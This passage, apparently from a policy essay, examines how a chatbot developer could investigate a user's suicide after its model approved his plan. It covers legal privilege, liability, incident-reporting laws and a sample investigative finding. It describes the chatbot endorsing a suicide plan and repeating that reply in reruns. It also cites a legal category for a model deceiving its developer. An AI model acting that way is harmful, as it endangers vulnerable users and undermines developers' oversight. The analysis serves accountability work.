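A finding that the reply probably contributed to Tom's death would help the company prevent another death, but it would also give his parents' lawyers strong evidence. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that the company published its report on the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The subpoena came first, so the report didn't cause it, but the state's lawyers could now read the report.

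Companies therefore often have their lawyers commission the investigation. In the United States, attorney-client privilege keeps confidential what a client and a lawyer tell each other so that the client can get legal advice. The work-product rule partly protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), so Tom's parents could still demand the log. But the company's analysis of the log might never reach them or the engineers who need it.

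A court may also order a developer to disclose an investigation report despite a claim of legal privilege. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank in 2020 to hand over an outside firm's report because it would have commissioned a similar one even without a lawsuit. In an earlier case about the retailer Target, a court protected an investigation that lawyers had set up alongside an ordinary one. A chatbot developer could likewise use two teams. One would establish what happened and how to fix it, and write on the assumption that a court will read the result. The other would advise on liability in confidence.

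A fix made after the harm can become evidence against the company. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that a product was defective. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, so a California jury might hear that the company changed its model after Tom died. Leaving the model unchanged is riskier, because if the company learns that its chatbot endorses suicide plans and keeps it running, the next family can ask for punitive damages.

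Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with technical help from the airline and manufacturer, but without their lawyers. Plaintiffs suing for damages can't use the board's report, including its finding on the probable cause. They can use the investigators' factual reports, but have to prove the cause themselves.

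The drug system is well suited to detecting chatbot harms, because a death after a conversation may look like any other suicide until somebody collects many reports. The aviation system is better for explaining a single death, but it depends on a public body that can take control of the wreckage, and no such body exists for conversation logs. If legislators protected developers' findings from use in court without creating such a body, families would lose evidence and have only the company's word that it had investigated.

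### Would one death have to be reported?

| Law | What the company must report | Time limit | Tom's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days | No |
| California SB 243 | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services | From July 2027 | Not as a death |
| New York RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
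| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including a death | 10 days for a death, once the rules apply | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including a death | Without undue delay | Possibly |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, one after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. A chatbot's approval of one man's plan fits none of these,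 unless a court interprets "loss of control" to include any reply the developer didn't want.

SB 53 also requires developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. This requirement does not cover other dangers, so it would not have required anyone to act on message 3,899.

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, is closer to Tom's situation. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. But the annual report it requires contains only totals, not individual cases. If the chatbot gave Tom a helpline number in March and approved of his plan in June, the report would include only the helpline referral.

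New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act largely on California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists New York's shorter deadline as one of the differences. Tom's parents cannot obtain incident reports under either state's public-records law. New York will publish anonymised summaries from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

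The EU's AI Act covers single deaths. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes a "causal link" or the reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspected link is enough, and the provider must report it within ten days of learning of the incident. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

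But the act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, doesn't include ordinary conversation. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already applies, and is the most likely to cover a user like Tom in Europe. Even so, a company could argue that it has no serious incident to report until someone shows that the model led to the death, and a company that never investigates could argue this indefinitely. A rule like the one for drugs, which covers any death reported in connection with the product, would remove the incentive not to investigate.

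### A sample finding

After the steps above, the investigators could write this about Tom:

> Message 3,900 was unsafe because it approved of a suicide plan. All five reviewers judged it unsafe before they learned the outcome. The model gave the same kind of reply in 30 of 200 reruns, so this was a recurring fault. On the day we confirmed this, we recommended withdrawing the model. The message may have contributed to Tom's death. The reviewers estimated a 35% to 70% chance, with a middle estimate of 55%, that he would have survived the week if the chatbot had instead urged him to get help that night. He cancelled an appointment the morning after the message, and his last note repeats the chatbot's words, which suggests that it influenced him. However, he had long been depressed and had described the plan before the reply. Results from 600 similar users are weak evidence of an effect. We can't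 determine whether he would have lived if he had never used the chatbot.

If the clinic's records had shown that Tom cancelled the appointment on the morning of 13 June, the first paragraph would stay the same. The second would lose one of its two main pieces of evidence. The reviewers would probably lower their estimates, but the company would still have to withdraw the model.
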